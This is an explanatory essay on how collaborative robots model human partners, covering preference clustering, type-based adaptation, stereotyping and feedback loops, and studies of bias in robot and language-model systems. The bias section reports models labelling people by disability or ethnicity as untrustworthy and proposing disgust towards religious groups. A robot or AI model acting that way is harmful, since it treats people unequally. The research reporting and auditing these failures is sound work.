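The 2015 experiment was very similar to our sanding bench. An industrial robot held a box while a person brushed one side of the box to imitate refinishing a surface. Fifteen people provided demonstrations, and the algorithm sorted them into four clusters. The clusters differed in whether the robot moved the box left or right, and in whether it tilted and lowered the box.

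Another 36 people then each did the task under three conditions, in a balanced order. In the manual condition, they directed the robot by voice. In another, the robot used four types and reward functions written by an expert, who had adjusted them until the robot behaved satisfactorily. In the remaining condition, it used the learned types and rewards. The researchers analysed data from 30 people, excluding two who had left survey questions unanswered and four more chosen at random to keep the groups equal.

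| | Manual control | Expert-written rewards | Learned types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean completion time | 107.4 s | 111.4 s | 102.8 s |
| Standard deviation of completion time | 33.0 s | 8.9 s | 8.3 s |
| Mean time the person was idle | 89.8 s | 92.9 s | 85.2 s |

Neither completion time nor idle time differed significantly between the conditions, but completion times varied far less when the robot used learned types than when people controlled it manually. A factory might value this consistency even without a faster average, because it makes work easier to schedule.

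Nikolaidis and colleagues then compared results across the four positions where participants stood. At the far-left position, a few simple movements brought the box within comfortable reach, and manual control was significantly faster. The robot with learned types was significantly faster at the middle-left and far-right positions. Several people had also struggled to find the right commands at the middle-right position, but the researchers reported no significant gain there. Because the researchers made these comparisons after seeing the overall results, the findings are weaker evidence than a prediction tested in advance. They suggest that anticipation helps most when people find it hard to work out what to tell the robot.

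Participants agreed more strongly that the robot anticipated their actions in both automatic conditions than under manual control. They rated the robot with learned types as more responsive than the one with expert-written rewards, but rated the two similarly on several other measures, including trustworthiness and how accurately the robots acted. The algorithm therefore did about as well as a human expert who had tuned the rewards by hand.

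Several participants still preferred manual control, and some complained that the automatic robots made unnecessary movements. People who were faster under manual control tended to prefer it, with a correlation of −0.58 between completion time and preference for control. The four types described where people wanted the box but not whether they wanted the robot to choose the position, so a robot could identify someone's type correctly and still annoy them by acting on it.

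The experiment also had no condition in which the robot used one sensible policy for everyone. The results therefore compare learned types with manual control and with types chosen by an expert, but they don't measure how much using types helps at all.

### Kinds of people or kinds of situation?

Nikolaidis and colleagues told participants where to stand and which side of the box to refinish. Each person worked from all four positions, and the researchers acknowledge that what a participant wanted from the robot was "dependent on his position". The same person would want the box on the left in one trial and on the right in another. The learned clusters divided the demonstrations mainly by the direction and tilt of the box, while the expert sorted people by the position in which they finished the task. The clusters may therefore describe four situations rather than four kinds of people.

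This matters mainly if the robot stores "left, tilted" in a worker's user model and starts from that position the next morning, when the worker may be standing somewhere else. A robot that infers the type afresh each time can still move the box to a useful place, and one that could see where the worker stood might not need these types. To find out whether the people themselves differed, researchers would have to compare people standing in the same place, then check whether each person stayed in the same cluster on other days.

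Nikolaidis and colleagues had partly done this in 2014 with a different task. Eighteen people placed screws in three positions for a robot to drill, and the algorithm found two types. "Safe" people wanted every screw in place before any drilling began, while "efficient" people wanted the robot to drill each screw as soon as they had placed it. Everyone faced the same situation, so where people stood can't explain this split. When the researchers left out each person in turn and had the algorithm classify them, its labels matched a human expert's 96.5% of the time. But each person gave only three demonstrations in one training phase, so being "safe" may have been a lasting preference or just a reaction to an unfamiliar robot with a drill.

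Types also helped the robot in the drilling task when workers departed from their demonstrations. The researchers simulated workers who increasingly placed screws in an order they had not demonstrated. A robot that had learned only from the worker's own demonstrations did worse as the deviations grew, because it reached situations they did not cover. A robot that used types maintained its performance because other workers of the same type had provided relevant examples.

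People may also share one preference and differ on another. Nemlekar, Modi and colleagues (2021), in *Two-Stage Clustering of Human Preferences for Action Prediction in Assembly Tasks*, asked people to assemble an IKEA bookcase without telling them what order to follow. The task required 32 connections, which could be made in an enormous number of orders, but the 18 people who finished fell into three main clusters based on the order in which they dealt with boards, connectors and shelves. Among those who attached all the shelves one after another, some attached every shelf on one side before turning to the other, while others attached both sides of each shelf at once.

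Nemlekar and colleagues used these two levels to predict which parts a robot should bring next. Grouping people by the exact order of their connections gave 69% accuracy. Grouping them by broader stages raised this to 80%, and adding the smaller differences within each stage raised it to 82%. Errors remained at points where people who had worked identically began to diverge, and for people who fitted no cluster. In a separate online assembly game, 52 people took an average of 55.8 seconds with help based on types and 66.9 without it. Like the box experiment, this one did not compare help based on types with help based on a single common sequence.

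Types can also appear in one version of a task and not in another. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) examines artificial partners in Overcooked, a video game in which two players prepare and serve food together. The partners' playing styles formed distinct clusters in two of the five kitchens but were more uniform in the other three, probably because those kitchens needed simpler coordination. Types learned at one workbench may therefore not apply at a bench with a different layout.

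### Types that can change during a task

A worker may also change strategy halfway through a job. TALENTS, an artificial partner for the video game Overcooked, handles this by treating a type as what someone is doing now rather than as a permanent trait. Li, Shi and colleagues introduced it in July 2025 in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*. An expanded account, *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, followed in November. TALENTS controls no physical robot, but it has the same problem of adapting to a new partner without a practice period, which researchers call *zero-shot coordination*.

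The researchers first trained a varied population of artificial players, for example by rewarding some for washing plates and penalising others for it. They then recorded these players working together and trained a neural network to compress a stretch of play into eight numbers from which it could predict the player's next actions. Players with similar strategies have similar numbers, so a standard clustering algorithm could sort the players into types. To train TALENTS without any human data, the researchers generated new partners from each cluster and let it learn how best to work with each one.

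During a game, TALENTS compares what its partner does with what each type would probably have done. If type *i* gave the partner's actual action a probability of pᵢ, TALENTS changes the weight wᵢ on that type in two steps:

w̃ᵢ ∝ wᵢ pᵢ^η, then wᵢ′ = (1 − α) w̃ᵢ + α/K.

The first step resembles Bayes' rule, with η controlling how strongly each action counts. The second step takes a fraction α of the total weight and divides it equally among all *K* types, so no type's weight falls close to zero, however badly that type has predicted so far. TALENTS then acts the way it learned to act with the type that has the most weight.

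Suppose there are two types, "low" and "high", and each action triples the odds of the correct type. If a worker behaves like "low" for 100 actions and then switches, a robot using only the first step needs about 100 "high" actions before it favors "high". If α is 0.1, the weight on "high" never falls below 0.05, and three "high" actions are enough. However, the robot never becomes completely certain and can mistake a few unusual actions for a switch.

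Li, Shi and colleagues tested the second step by removing it and replacing the artificial partner halfway through a game. The full version adapted, but the version without the step held so strongly to its belief about the original partner's strategy that it failed to update it, and it scored notably less in the second half. This shows that a robot needs to be able to revise a belief even after becoming confident in it, though a sudden change of partner is a more extreme test than a worker who gradually gets tired.

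In the human study, 119 people recruited online each played three four-minute rounds in one of three kitchens. Their partners were TALENTS, GAMMA (which also trains with generated partners but does not sort them into types) and a simpler agent trained to do well with a whole population. The researchers slowed all the agents to human speed and excluded players who were inactive or failed attention checks. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of the other agents. People also rated TALENTS higher for fluency and trust than the simpler agent, but its advantage over GAMMA on those ratings was not significant.

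These results are encouraging, especially because the types came entirely from artificial players. But TALENTS differs from the methods it was compared with in several ways, so the human study doesn't isolate the effect of the types. A test with artificial partners in one kitchen provides more direct evidence. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* reports an average score of 651 with one type, 620 with four, 866 with eleven and 649 with sixteen. Using eleven types, the number recommended by the clustering method, therefore raised the score by a third over using one, while using four or sixteen gave no improvement.

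TALENTS also did worse than the simpler agent in a kitchen where the players are physically separated and each has a fixed role. Many of the generated partners were unskilled or uncooperative, and the researchers suspect that training with them gave TALENTS too little practice at the task itself. They also acknowledge that it can adapt only to people who behave somewhat like the players in its training data.

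### A few policies for many users

A company may want a small number of types even if individual models would serve people better. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, give the example of powered exoskeletons, wearable frames that help people move their legs. The US Food and Drug Administration classifies medical exoskeletons as Class II devices, and its requirements include software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. If every user's exoskeleton learned its own policy, the manufacturer would have to validate a growing number of policies. With three or five policies, it could validate them all before selling any exoskeletons.

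This is a sensible argument for keeping the number of policies small, but it doesn't show that people fall into three or five types. A manufacturer might also reduce the burden by validating one controller over a range of settings, such as every box height between 80 and 120 centimetres, and letting users adjust it within that range. This would be harder for a learned policy whose behaviour can change in ways that one number can't describe.

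Their method, PREC, asks users to label short recordings of movement as good or bad. It first uses everyone's recordings, without the labels, to learn a general description of how the robot moves. It then trains a reward model for each group and assigns each user to the group whose model best explains their labels. It repeatedly retrains the models on the updated groups and reassigns the users. Each model also gives a small weight, 0.05 in the experiments, to labels from users outside its group, so that a few members' mistakes don't entirely determine a small group's model. The robot then learns one policy from each reward model. Unlike the methods above, PREC lets the company choose the number of groups.

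Kim, Lee and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated walking and running robots, using 30 scripted users instead of people. Each user labelled 50 recordings for two of the robots and 100 for the other two. The researchers created two, three or five groups and compared the results with those from single policies for everyone, a separate policy for each user, and methods that adjust one reward model to each user. They measured how well the resulting movements satisfied each user's true preferences and reported the average, the average among the worst-off 30%, and the geometric mean, which falls when satisfaction is unequal.

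With accurate labels, sorting people into either three or five groups worked better than every alternative on all three measures for all four robots. This mostly held when the researchers changed 16% or 28% of the labels to imitate human mistakes. A single policy for everyone was a compromise between conflicting preferences, while a separate model for each person had too few labels to learn from.

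PREC sometimes outperformed the alternatives but still satisfied users poorly. Satisfaction could range from 0 to 1, and the scripted users called a movement good if it scored above 0.5. For Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, PREC's satisfaction score averaged 0.47 across the three group counts, and only 0.17 among the worst-off 30% of users. For Hopper, which has one leg, the figures were 0.77 and 0.59. A company that checked only whether grouping had improved the results could overlook how badly the Ant policies served some users.

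The researchers also varied the number of labels for Hopper, and the results followed the pattern in the earlier calculation. With 10 to 50 labels per user, PREC generally did much better than individual policies. With 500, individual policies had the highest average and geometric mean. For the worst-off users, a single policy did as well or nearly as well as any other method when labels were scarce, but their satisfaction fell sharply as the number of labels rose from 100 to 500. Kim, Lee and colleagues argue that groups remain useful even with plenty of labels, because a company may still be unable to validate a policy for everyone. But users would then be giving up some satisfaction so that the company could manage validation, and the company should not describe the result as the best fit for each person.

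The results also depend on how the researchers constructed the users. Each scripted user scored movements by three features, such as stability, keeping a steady direction and staying close to a target speed. Users gave these features different weights, which were never negative and added up to one. In separate tests of whether PREC could recover groups, the researchers arranged the weights in two groups, in three groups, near the edges of the possible range or at random. Groups are easier to find when the researchers have built them into the weights. For the satisfaction tests, the researchers only plot the users' weights and don't state the distribution they drew them from.

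All the users therefore wanted the same three things and disagreed only about their relative importance. Nobody preferred a different target speed, for example, whereas workers at our bench may want the box to move in opposite directions. These shared goals probably made the single policy look better than it would with real people, because improving any feature helped everyone or at least harmed nobody. Every user also had the same 0.5 threshold for calling a movement good. Two real people with identical tastes may differ in strictness, and PREC could then put them in different groups because one complains more.

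## When does a human type become a stereotype?

A human type starts as a guess about one person, based on how other people behaved. It becomes a stereotype when the robot keeps applying it after that person's behaviour has contradicted it. The two look the same at the start of a task, because the robot has not yet seen the person do anything that could contradict the guess.

Designers can turn a type into a stereotype without any prejudice about the group, just by underestimating how much its members vary. The formula for blending a type with an individual relies on their estimate of that variation. Suppose the type averages 90 centimetres and the newcomer has averaged 120 over 20 boxes. If the designers assume a standard deviation of 5 centimetres within the type, the newcomer's record gets 83% of the weight and the robot holds the next box at 115. If they assume 1 centimetre, the record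 gets 17% and the robot holds the box at 95. If they assume that everyone in the type is identical, the robot will stay at 90 however long the newcomer's record grows.

### A librarian program that used stereotypes

In computing, "stereotype" began with almost the opposite meaning. *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (Rich, 1979) used it for a deliberate first guess that a program should give up as it learned more. Rich's program, Grundy, suggested novels, as a librarian would. The *Preface* to a later volume on user modelling names Grundy as one of the field's possible starting points.

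A stereotype in Grundy was a cluster of characteristics, each with a value and a confidence rating from 0 to 1,000. Every new user got the stereotype ANY-PERSON, which predicted middling tastes with very low ratings, so that almost any later evidence would override it. A user who typed the name John also got MAN, which predicted that he would tolerate violence, enjoy suspense and dislike romance.

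In Rich's sample dialogue, John describes himself with several words, including "jewish". Grundy infers that he is politically liberal and interested in religion, and suggests a novel about a girl who nearly becomes a nun. John turns it down. Because Grundy stores the reasons for each inference, it can ask about them one at a time. John's fourth answer shows that he isn't interested in man's relationship to God, and Grundy corrects that inference.

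Grundy could also revise the stereotypes themselves. The MAN stereotype at first predicted a strong taste for fast, suspenseful books. Its values for speed and suspense both fell considerably during the trial, which Rich attributed to the difference between American men in general and the intellectuals using the program.

Twenty-three people tried Grundy. They liked the sound of 72% of its suggestions (102 of 141), compared with 47% of books picked at random (54 of 114). The user models therefore beat chance, but Rich did not test Grundy without MAN, or against one list of popular novels for everyone, so the trial doesn't show that guessing from a first name helped. Grundy inferred from stereotypes that ten users were interested in the conflict between art and science. It was right about nine of them. The tenth fitted three stereotypes that predicted the interest but did not have it, and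 Rich concluded that a stereotype is "an expression of a tendency and not an absolute truth".

### Behaviour or social category?

The "safe" type in the drilling experiment described earlier came from how people did the task, whereas Grundy's MAN type came from a name, which has no direct connection to reading. Andriella and colleagues use "social stereotypes" for the second kind of generalisation, which is based on categories such as gender, age, race, culture or disability. They argue that a robot that relies on these stereotypes has stopped modelling the individual, and that robots are especially likely to do this when they have little data.

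When a robot can observe a preference, it soon no longer needs the category. Suppose 60% of older workers like the box low and 60% of younger workers like it high. A robot that goes by age will get the first box right 60% of the time. Under the same model of noisy choice as before, a robot that ignores age but has seen one choice will be right 73% of the time. Adding age to that one choice never changes which height the robot picks, because the choice shifts the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) by 1 and age shifts them by only 0.41. Age can break a tie later, when the choices are evenly split, but this benefit is small, and relying on age means that 40% of older workers get the wrong height first from every new robot they meet.

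However, a robot that uses types found in behaviour can still treat social groups unequally. Suppose that most people in the robot's records who wanted a low box were tired and also wanted the robot to work slowly. A worker in a wheelchair then asks for a low box. The robot assigns them to the same type and slows down, although they only wanted to reach the top edge. It has recorded nothing about disability, but it now treats a wheelchair user as someone who can't keep up. The records may also contain no wheelchair users, in which case none of the available types describes this worker.

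### How a robot becomes sure of a false type

Stereotyping can also happen without any social category, when the robot's list of types is too short. Suppose the list contains only "likes low" and "likes high", which the robot initially treats as equally likely, and the worker has no preference between the two heights and chooses at random. Each low choice adds 1 to the log-odds of "likes low", and each high choice subtracts 1.

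The robot needs log-odds of about 4.6 to be at least 99% sure of a type, so a lead of five choices is enough. After 25 boxes, a split of 15 to 10 gives that lead. A fair coin produces a split at least that uneven about 42% of the time, so the robot will be at least 99% sure of a false type that often.

More data makes this worse, because random choices tend to drift further from an even split in absolute numbers as they accumulate, even though the proportions get closer to half. After 100 boxes, the robot assigns at least 99% probability to one type in about 62% of cases. In about 65% of cases, it reaches that level at some point during the first 25 boxes, though later choices may lower it again. A robot that stops learning as soon as it reaches 99% will always settle on one type, after 25 boxes on average.

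The arithmetic is correct at every step, but Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses only with one another. A record of 15 low choices and 10 high ones is 148 times as likely from someone who likes low boxes as from someone who likes high ones. It is 1.65 times as likely from someone with no preference as from someone who likes low boxes, but the robot can't reach that conclusion because "no preference" isn't one of its hypotheses. The same thing happens with a worker who would like the box at 105 centimetres and is offered only 90 or 120, since both are equally far from that height.

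### When the robot influences the evidence

A robot that acts on its belief about a worker also changes what the worker does. If it decides that the worker likes the box low, it offers the box low. The worker lowers the stool, gets used to the position and stops asking for anything else. The robot then counts each box the worker accepts as further evidence of that preference. Andriella and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop in which people respond to how the robot treats them and their response confirms its model. Rich had noticed part of the problem with Grundy in 1979. The system gave early inferences no formal priority, but they affected its later questions and so counted for more.

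Suppose the worker in the calculation still has no preference, but four times out of five accepts whatever height the robot offers, because changing it takes effort. The robot offers the height it currently estimates the worker prefers, and picks at random when the estimate is tied. After 25 boxes, it assigns a probability of at least 99% to one type in 99.8% of cases, up from 42%. The first few boxes mainly determine which type that is.

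Checking the robot's accuracy would not reveal the mistake. Once the robot has settled on "likes low", it offers the low position, predicts that the worker will take it and is right 80% of the time. If a different worker really did like the box low and chose freely, the same prediction would be right only 73% of the time, so the robot would appear to understand the worker with no preference better. Andriella and colleagues argue more generally that a robot that confirms its own assumptions predicts people well and grows more confident, so the entrenched error looks like an improvement in its performance. Their argument is conceptual, with no experiment measuring such a loop in a robot. Offering this worker the high position would test the label directly. A worker who liked the box low would usually ask to change it, but this one will accept it 80% of the time.

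The error can also persist after the person stops working with the robot. Andriella and colleagues warn that a company may archive one person's model and later reuse it for someone else, or build it into the robot's default settings. At the bench, a height that one worker accepted out of indifference could become the starting point for every new employee.

### Evidence of social stereotyping by robots

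In *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*, Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022) tested a published system for controlling a robot arm. The system used CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images to text. In each of 1.3 million simulated trials, the arm faced two blocks covered in passport-style photographs of people who had classified their own race and sex, then received one of 62 commands, such as "pack the doctor block in the brown box".

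The robot put blocks with men's faces in the box in about 50% of runs and blocks with women's faces in about 40%. It placed Black women's faces less often than white women's or Black men's. When the command was for a "criminal block", it chose a Black man's face about 10% more often than when the command was for a "person block". It was less likely to choose women of any ethnicity as the "doctor block".

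Nothing in the photographs showed who was a doctor or a criminal, so the right response was to leave both blocks on the table. The robot did so in 33% of trials. Hundt and colleagues point out that a robot with its emergency stop pressed would have scored 100%. Like the robot limited to "low" and "high", this one usually picked one of the available options when neither was correct.

The study showed that biases in a model trained on internet data can affect a robot's physical actions. It did not involve a partner whose preferences the robot was trying to learn. The researchers counted any statistically significant difference between groups as a stereotype, so they measured unequal treatment, not whether the robot would revise a belief about one person.

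*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Hundt, Azeem and colleagues, 2024) came closer to collaboration by testing large language models on decisions that a robot might hand over to them. In one prompt, the model acted as a collaborative manufacturing robot and had to predict whether it could place low, medium or high trust in a person. In another, it acted as a cleaning robot and had to guess how clean its owner wanted the house. The researchers changed only the description of the person and compared the probabilities the model gave each answer. For choices between two people, they averaged the results over both orders in case the model favoured whoever came first.

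*Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence*, from King's College London, reports that every model tested was prone to discrimination. The models labelled people described as "gypsy" or "mute" untrustworthy, but not those described as "european" or "able-bodied", and one model proposed that the robot show disgust towards Christians, Muslims and Jews. Several of the tasks extended published robotics research, including a system in which a robot kept different distances from people according to their assumed culture. Designers might therefore give a robot such information, and the robot could also pick it up from conversation or a camera.

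The question about trust matters at our bench because a robot could use the answer to decide how much weight to give a worker's commands. In the model of noisy choice, giving them less weight means lowering β. If β falls from 1 to 0.5, the robot needs six low choices instead of three to reach 95% confidence that the worker likes the box low. A mute worker whose choices the robot gave less weight would have to push the box down twice as often as a colleague to teach it the same preference. This is an extrapolation, since nobody in the study worked beside a robot.

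Tests published in 2026 leave the same gap. *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (2026) asked three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1, to plan a robot's route to one of two members of staff. The prompt described the staff as Tom, 25 and Asian, and Mary, 55 and American. Over 100 runs, the models consistently chose the same person. The two descriptions differ in name, age and origin, so the comparison can't show which detail mattered, and all three models were old by 2026. *FairLens* (2026) covers newer models, including GPT-5.2. It measures whether models that interpret images attach unsupported labels, such as a profession, to people from particular groups when they could answer "Cannot tell". Its tests consist of questions about images and don't involve a robot.

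Bias could also enter through the robot's sensing systems. *Humanoid Factors* (2026), a paper on design principles for humanoid robots, predicts that systems for recognising faces, voices and gaze may inherit known biases and make robots respond less accurately to some people. Suppose the robot often fails to understand "higher" in one worker's accent. It holds the box low, recognises no objection and becomes more confident that the worker likes it there. The worker has repeatedly contradicted the type, but the robot has no record of it. A biased speech recogniser could plausibly lead to a stereotype in this way, though *Humanoid Factors* only predicts the difference in accuracy and does not measure it in a shared task.

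### Which remedy addresses which harm?

One possible fix for the false certainty is to add "no preference" to the robot's list of types, and one for the feedback loop is to offer both heights so that the worker can contradict the robot. For the worker who has no preference and accepts four offers out of five, the table gives the chance that the robot is at least 99% sure of a false type after 25 boxes with each fix.

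| | Robot knows only "likes low" and "likes high" | Robot also considers "no preference" |
|---|---|---|
| Offers the height it thinks the worker likes | 99.8% | 47% |
| Offers a height at random | 42% | 0.1% |

Either change alone leaves a large risk. If the robot always offers the height it expects the worker to like, a worker with no preference produces much the same record as one with a real preference, so adding a type for workers with no preference only halves the risk. If the robot offers heights at random, the record is fair, but a robot with only two types still has to assign the worker one of them.

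Both changes have drawbacks. A worwho prefers the box low will typically choose that height in 18 of 25 free choices. A robot with only two types would then be almost certain of the preference, while one that also includes a "no preference" type would give it a probability of 92%. Random offers would also give this worker the wrong height for half the boxes. Andriella and colleagues recommend limited exploration throughout the robot's use, such as occasionally trying an alternative or asking whether an old inference still holds. They warn that unpredictability can distress some people, including some autistic children, and suggest introducing changes gradually and openly. A sanding robot could announce that it will try a higher position, then try it on an easy face with the sander off.

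Some workers may fit none of the types, not even "no preference". For example, a worker may want the lid high and the base low. The robot therefore needs a "none of these" option, which it can base on how well its best type predicts the worker's free choices. If "likes low" should predict 73% of those choices correctly but predicts only half of them over many boxes, the robot should set the types aside and rely on this worker's own record, or ask the worker.

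A different problem arises when a person's preferences change. Someone who has liked the box low for months may want it high after buying new glasses. TALENTS, the artificial video-game partner described earlier, can recover from such a change because it keeps some weight on every type. But a robot using this method at the bench would still choose between the same two types, so the worker who wants 105 centimetres would gain little.

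The robot needs to adjust to that worker individually, and the blending formula lets it do so if the designers estimate well how much people within each type vary. The estimate needs to include people whom the types fit badly. If the designers discard these people as outliers, they will conclude that members of each type are very alike, and the robot will be slow to adjust to anyone who differs.

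People could correct some errors immediately if they could see them. Andriella and colleagues argue that a robot should show what it has inferred about someone as well as what data it has collected, and let the person contest the inference and override the behaviour. Grundy already did a little of this when it asked John why he had rejected the novel. A worker can easily respond to "I think you like the box low, because you accepted it on the last ten boxes", but not to a label such as "cluster 3". This protects people from mistakes they can recognise, but they may not notice that the robot gives their corrections less weight than a colleague's, because each person sees only how the robot treats them. People also describe themselves unreliably, which was one of Rich's reasons for using stereotypes.

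Unequal treatment of this sort calls for an audit across users that reports more than an average. Suppose 18 workers like the box at 90 centimetres and two like it at 120, and the robot always holds it at 90. If each ten centimetres from a worker's preferred height loses one point, the average loss is only 0.3 points per face, but those two workers each lose 3 points per face. An audit should therefore report results for the people the robot serves worst, and check whether they share an accent, a disability or another characteristic. Auditors need information about social categories for this check, but the robot doesn't need it to choose a height. A company can therefore keep that information apart from the robot's records, ideally with the workers' consent.

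Andriella and colleagues recommend regular audits that also cover speech, face and gaze recognition, which designers often treat as neutral. If an audit finds that the robot keeps missing a worker's requests, someone still has to repair the speech recogniser or give that worker a button to use instead.

### The case for keeping types

A designer who bans generalisations and starts every user from the same point is still generalising. Grundy's neutral default, ANY-PERSON, was one of its stereotypes, and it differed from the others mainly in how readily the program discarded it. Rich (1983) argued in *Users are individuals* that a model of one typical user is often insufficient because people vary so much.

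Suppose 80% of workers like the box at 90 centimetres and 20% at 120, so the average is 96. If the robot starts at 96 for everyone, the majority lose 0.6 points per face and the minority lose 2.4. The rule treats everyone identically, but the people furthest from the average have to correct the robot most. The average also depends on whom the designers recorded. Andriella and colleagues note that training data often overrepresents people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

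Types can reduce that burden by letting the robot guess several preferences from one observation. If people who ask for a high box usually also want a lamp and a slow turn, a newcomer who asks for a high box may not have to ask for the other two. The robot should be less certain of those extra guesses than of the height the worker asked for, because they are the easiest way for a type to become a stereotype.

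Information about a social category can be useful when the person offers it for a purpose. A worker who says they use a wheelchair tells the robot something about their reach and the space their knees need. Records from other wheelchair users could give the robot a much better starting height than the average for people who stand. If the robot ignored those records to avoid stereotyping, the worker would have to explain the same thing at every new bench.

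## Does modelling the particular person make a better team?

Building a user model takes some of the worker's time, and the model can go wrong in the ways just described, so it is worth building only if it produces a better team than something simpler would. One idea researchers have pursued is that a robot has to model the particular person it works with. A rival idea is that a robot that has practised with enough different partners will work well with anyone, much as an experienced theatre nurse can assist a surgeon they have never met. If either idea is right, a robot with one rigid routine will do badly, so showing that a new robot beats a rigid one doesn't show which is right.

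### What counts as a better team?

Researchers measure how long a team takes to finish, how long each partner waits for the other, and how long both move at once. The last is a sign of *fluency*, meaning how smoothly the partners' actions fit together. The person then fills in a questionnaire about how fluent the work felt and how much they trusted the robot.

The timings depend on what the person wants as well as on how well the robot does its part. Suppose a person takes 4 seconds to place each of three screws, and a robot takes 6 seconds to drill each one. One worker wants to place the next screw while the robot drills the previous one. Another wants to place all three before the robot starts drilling. The table shows the result if the robot does exactly what each worker wants.

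| | Works in parallel | Places all screws first |
|---|---|---|
| Completion time | 22 s | 30 s |
| Both moving at once | 8 s | 0 s |
| Person waiting | 10 s | 18 s |

The second team looks worse on all three measures, and its robot could improve them all by ignoring the worker and drilling early. Nikolaidis and Shah (2013) used this kind of task in an experiment for *Human-Robot Cross-Training*. They left out completion time because it depended so much on each person's strategy, and compared fluency only among people who used the same strategy.

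Performance and trust can also conflict. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that always went for the better goal, whatever its user wanted. Its performance was by definition the best possible, but users trusted it less.

The timing of a question can change the rating. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) had 44 people sort crates in a virtual workshop while a humanoid robot carried the crates back and forth. One group could comment at any time on whether the robot kept enough distance, and the other was asked after every third crate. Prompted answers were positive 93% of the time, compared with 78% for unprompted ones. The unprompted answers matched how safe people later said they had felt much better than the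 prompted ones did. The prompts appeared just as the robot completed a delivery, which may have encouraged approval.

### Swapping roles

Human teams sometimes *cross-train*, swapping jobs to learn what the other members do and need. Nikolaidis and Shah used this idea to teach a robot. First the person places virtual screws and the robot drills them. The robot learns to predict the person by counting what they do after each of its own actions and updating the probabilities it gives to their next move. Then they swap, so that the robot can learn what the person wants from whoever is drilling. Each time the person chooses a drilling action in some state, the robot adds a fixed amount to its reward for that action in that state. It then calculates a new policy.

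In the experiment, 36 people from MIT each described how they liked to do the task, and the researchers deliberately started the robot with a policy that clearly differed from that preference. One group cross-trained. The other always placed the screws and rated each robot action good, neutral or bad, a standard way of training a robot by reward. Everyone then did the task with a real industrial arm called Abbie.

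After cross-training, the robot's policy matched 96% of the drilling actions that people said they wanted, compared with 75% after training by ratings. On a five-point scale, people's agreement that the robot, Abbie, had performed exactly as they preferred averaged 4.74 after cross-training and 3.12 after training by ratings. Agreement that "Abbie is trustworthy" averaged 4.05 after cross-training and 3.00 after training by ratings. The next table covers the 20 people who wanted to place each screw while the robot drilled the previous one.

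| | Cross-training | Training by ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Both moving at once | 5.44 s | 3.18 s |
| Person waiting | 7.19 s | 10.17 s |
| Robot waiting | 4.61 s | 9.22 s |

Cross-trained teams spent 71% more time moving together. People on these teams also waited 29% less, according to the averages Nikolaidis and Shah report. They give the reduction as 41%, but that is how much longer the other group waited.

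These are large differences for such a simple task, but they don't show that a robot needs a model of each person. Both robots learned from the individual, so the experiment compares two ways of learning. The 20 people in the fluency results also preferred the same strategy, so a robot programmed with it might have worked just as well for all of them.

The benefit may also have come from what the people learned about the robot. New Atlas, a technology news site, quotes Shah as saying that swapping roles helps the person adapt to the robot's capabilities and learn what it is likely to do, and that this adaptation produces the better performance. Consistent with this, some people in the ratings group waited because they weren't sure what Abbie would do next, and some stood back while the arm moved.

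Nikolaidis and colleagues acknowledge that people can also find cross-training tedious on complex tasks, because learning a separate model of each person takes many rounds. This was one reason for their work on types, described earlier.

### Learning from a shorter task

Another way to save the person's time is to learn their preferences on a small job and apply them to a large one. Nemlekar, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks*, call the small job a *canonical task*. Their example is a user who likes to leave the high-effort actions until the end. The robot describes each action by features such as effort and assumes the person weighs these features similarly in both tasks, because knowing only the order of the parts would not help it with a different product. A worker who sands the easy faces of a small box first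 would then probably start with the easy panels of a large cabinet, so the robot could have the right panel ready without having seen this worker sand a cabinet.

The small job has to be well chosen. If the hardest face of the small box is also the furthest from the worker, the robot can't tell whether they put it off because it was hard or because it was far away, and in the cabinet the hardest part may not be the furthest. Nemlekar, Sivagnanadasan and colleagues (2024) say in *Selecting Source Tasks for Transfer Learning of Human Preferences* that earlier studies relied on human experts to design or pick a suitable small task, and they set out to remove that dependence.

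*Transfer Learning of Human Preferences for Proactive Robot Assistance in Assembly Tasks* (Nemlekar, Dhanaraj and colleagues, 2023) reports that a robot using transferred preferences significantly reduced people's idle time and improved their experience, compared with a robot that only reacted to them. This is encouraging for factories, where few people want to demonstrate a long assembly just to train a robot. However, the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of modelling a particular person from the benefit of anticipating at all. A robot that fetched parts in the most common order, without modelling the individual, would also save some waiting.

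### Learning over repeated rounds

*Multi-Cycle Spatio-Temporal Adaptation in Human-Robot Teaming* (Cuellar, Hagenow and Shah, 2026) comes closer to isolating the value of knowing an individual. It presents RAPIDDS, a planning system for jobs that the same person and robot repeat many times. RAPIDDS estimates how long the person takes over each step and where they move while doing it. For a new person, its movement estimates can start from recordings of other people, and it updates them after each round.

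Before each round, RAPIDDS searches for the schedule and robot movements with the lowest

time + γ × closeness + λ × repetition.

Closeness is high when the robot's path passes near where it expects the person to be. γ sets how much extra time the robot will spend to keep its distance. The last term discourages assigning the same steps to the same partner every time, so the robot sees the person do a range of steps early on. In their simulations, the researchers set λ to zero once the robot had learned enough to concentrate on the best plan.

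In the main test, a person loosens a vice and then secures a workpiece in it, while the robot moves paint from a left-hand and a right-hand tray into a bowl. Either of them can then do the brushing. A person who secures the workpiece with their left hand is in the way of a robot reaching for the left tray. But the robot has to choose which tray to empty first while the person is still loosening the vice, before it can see which hand they will use. If it can't predict the hand, it has to risk getting in the way, take a slower path or stop and wait, depending on γ. Once it has learned that this person uses their left hand, it can empty the left tray first and avoid all three.

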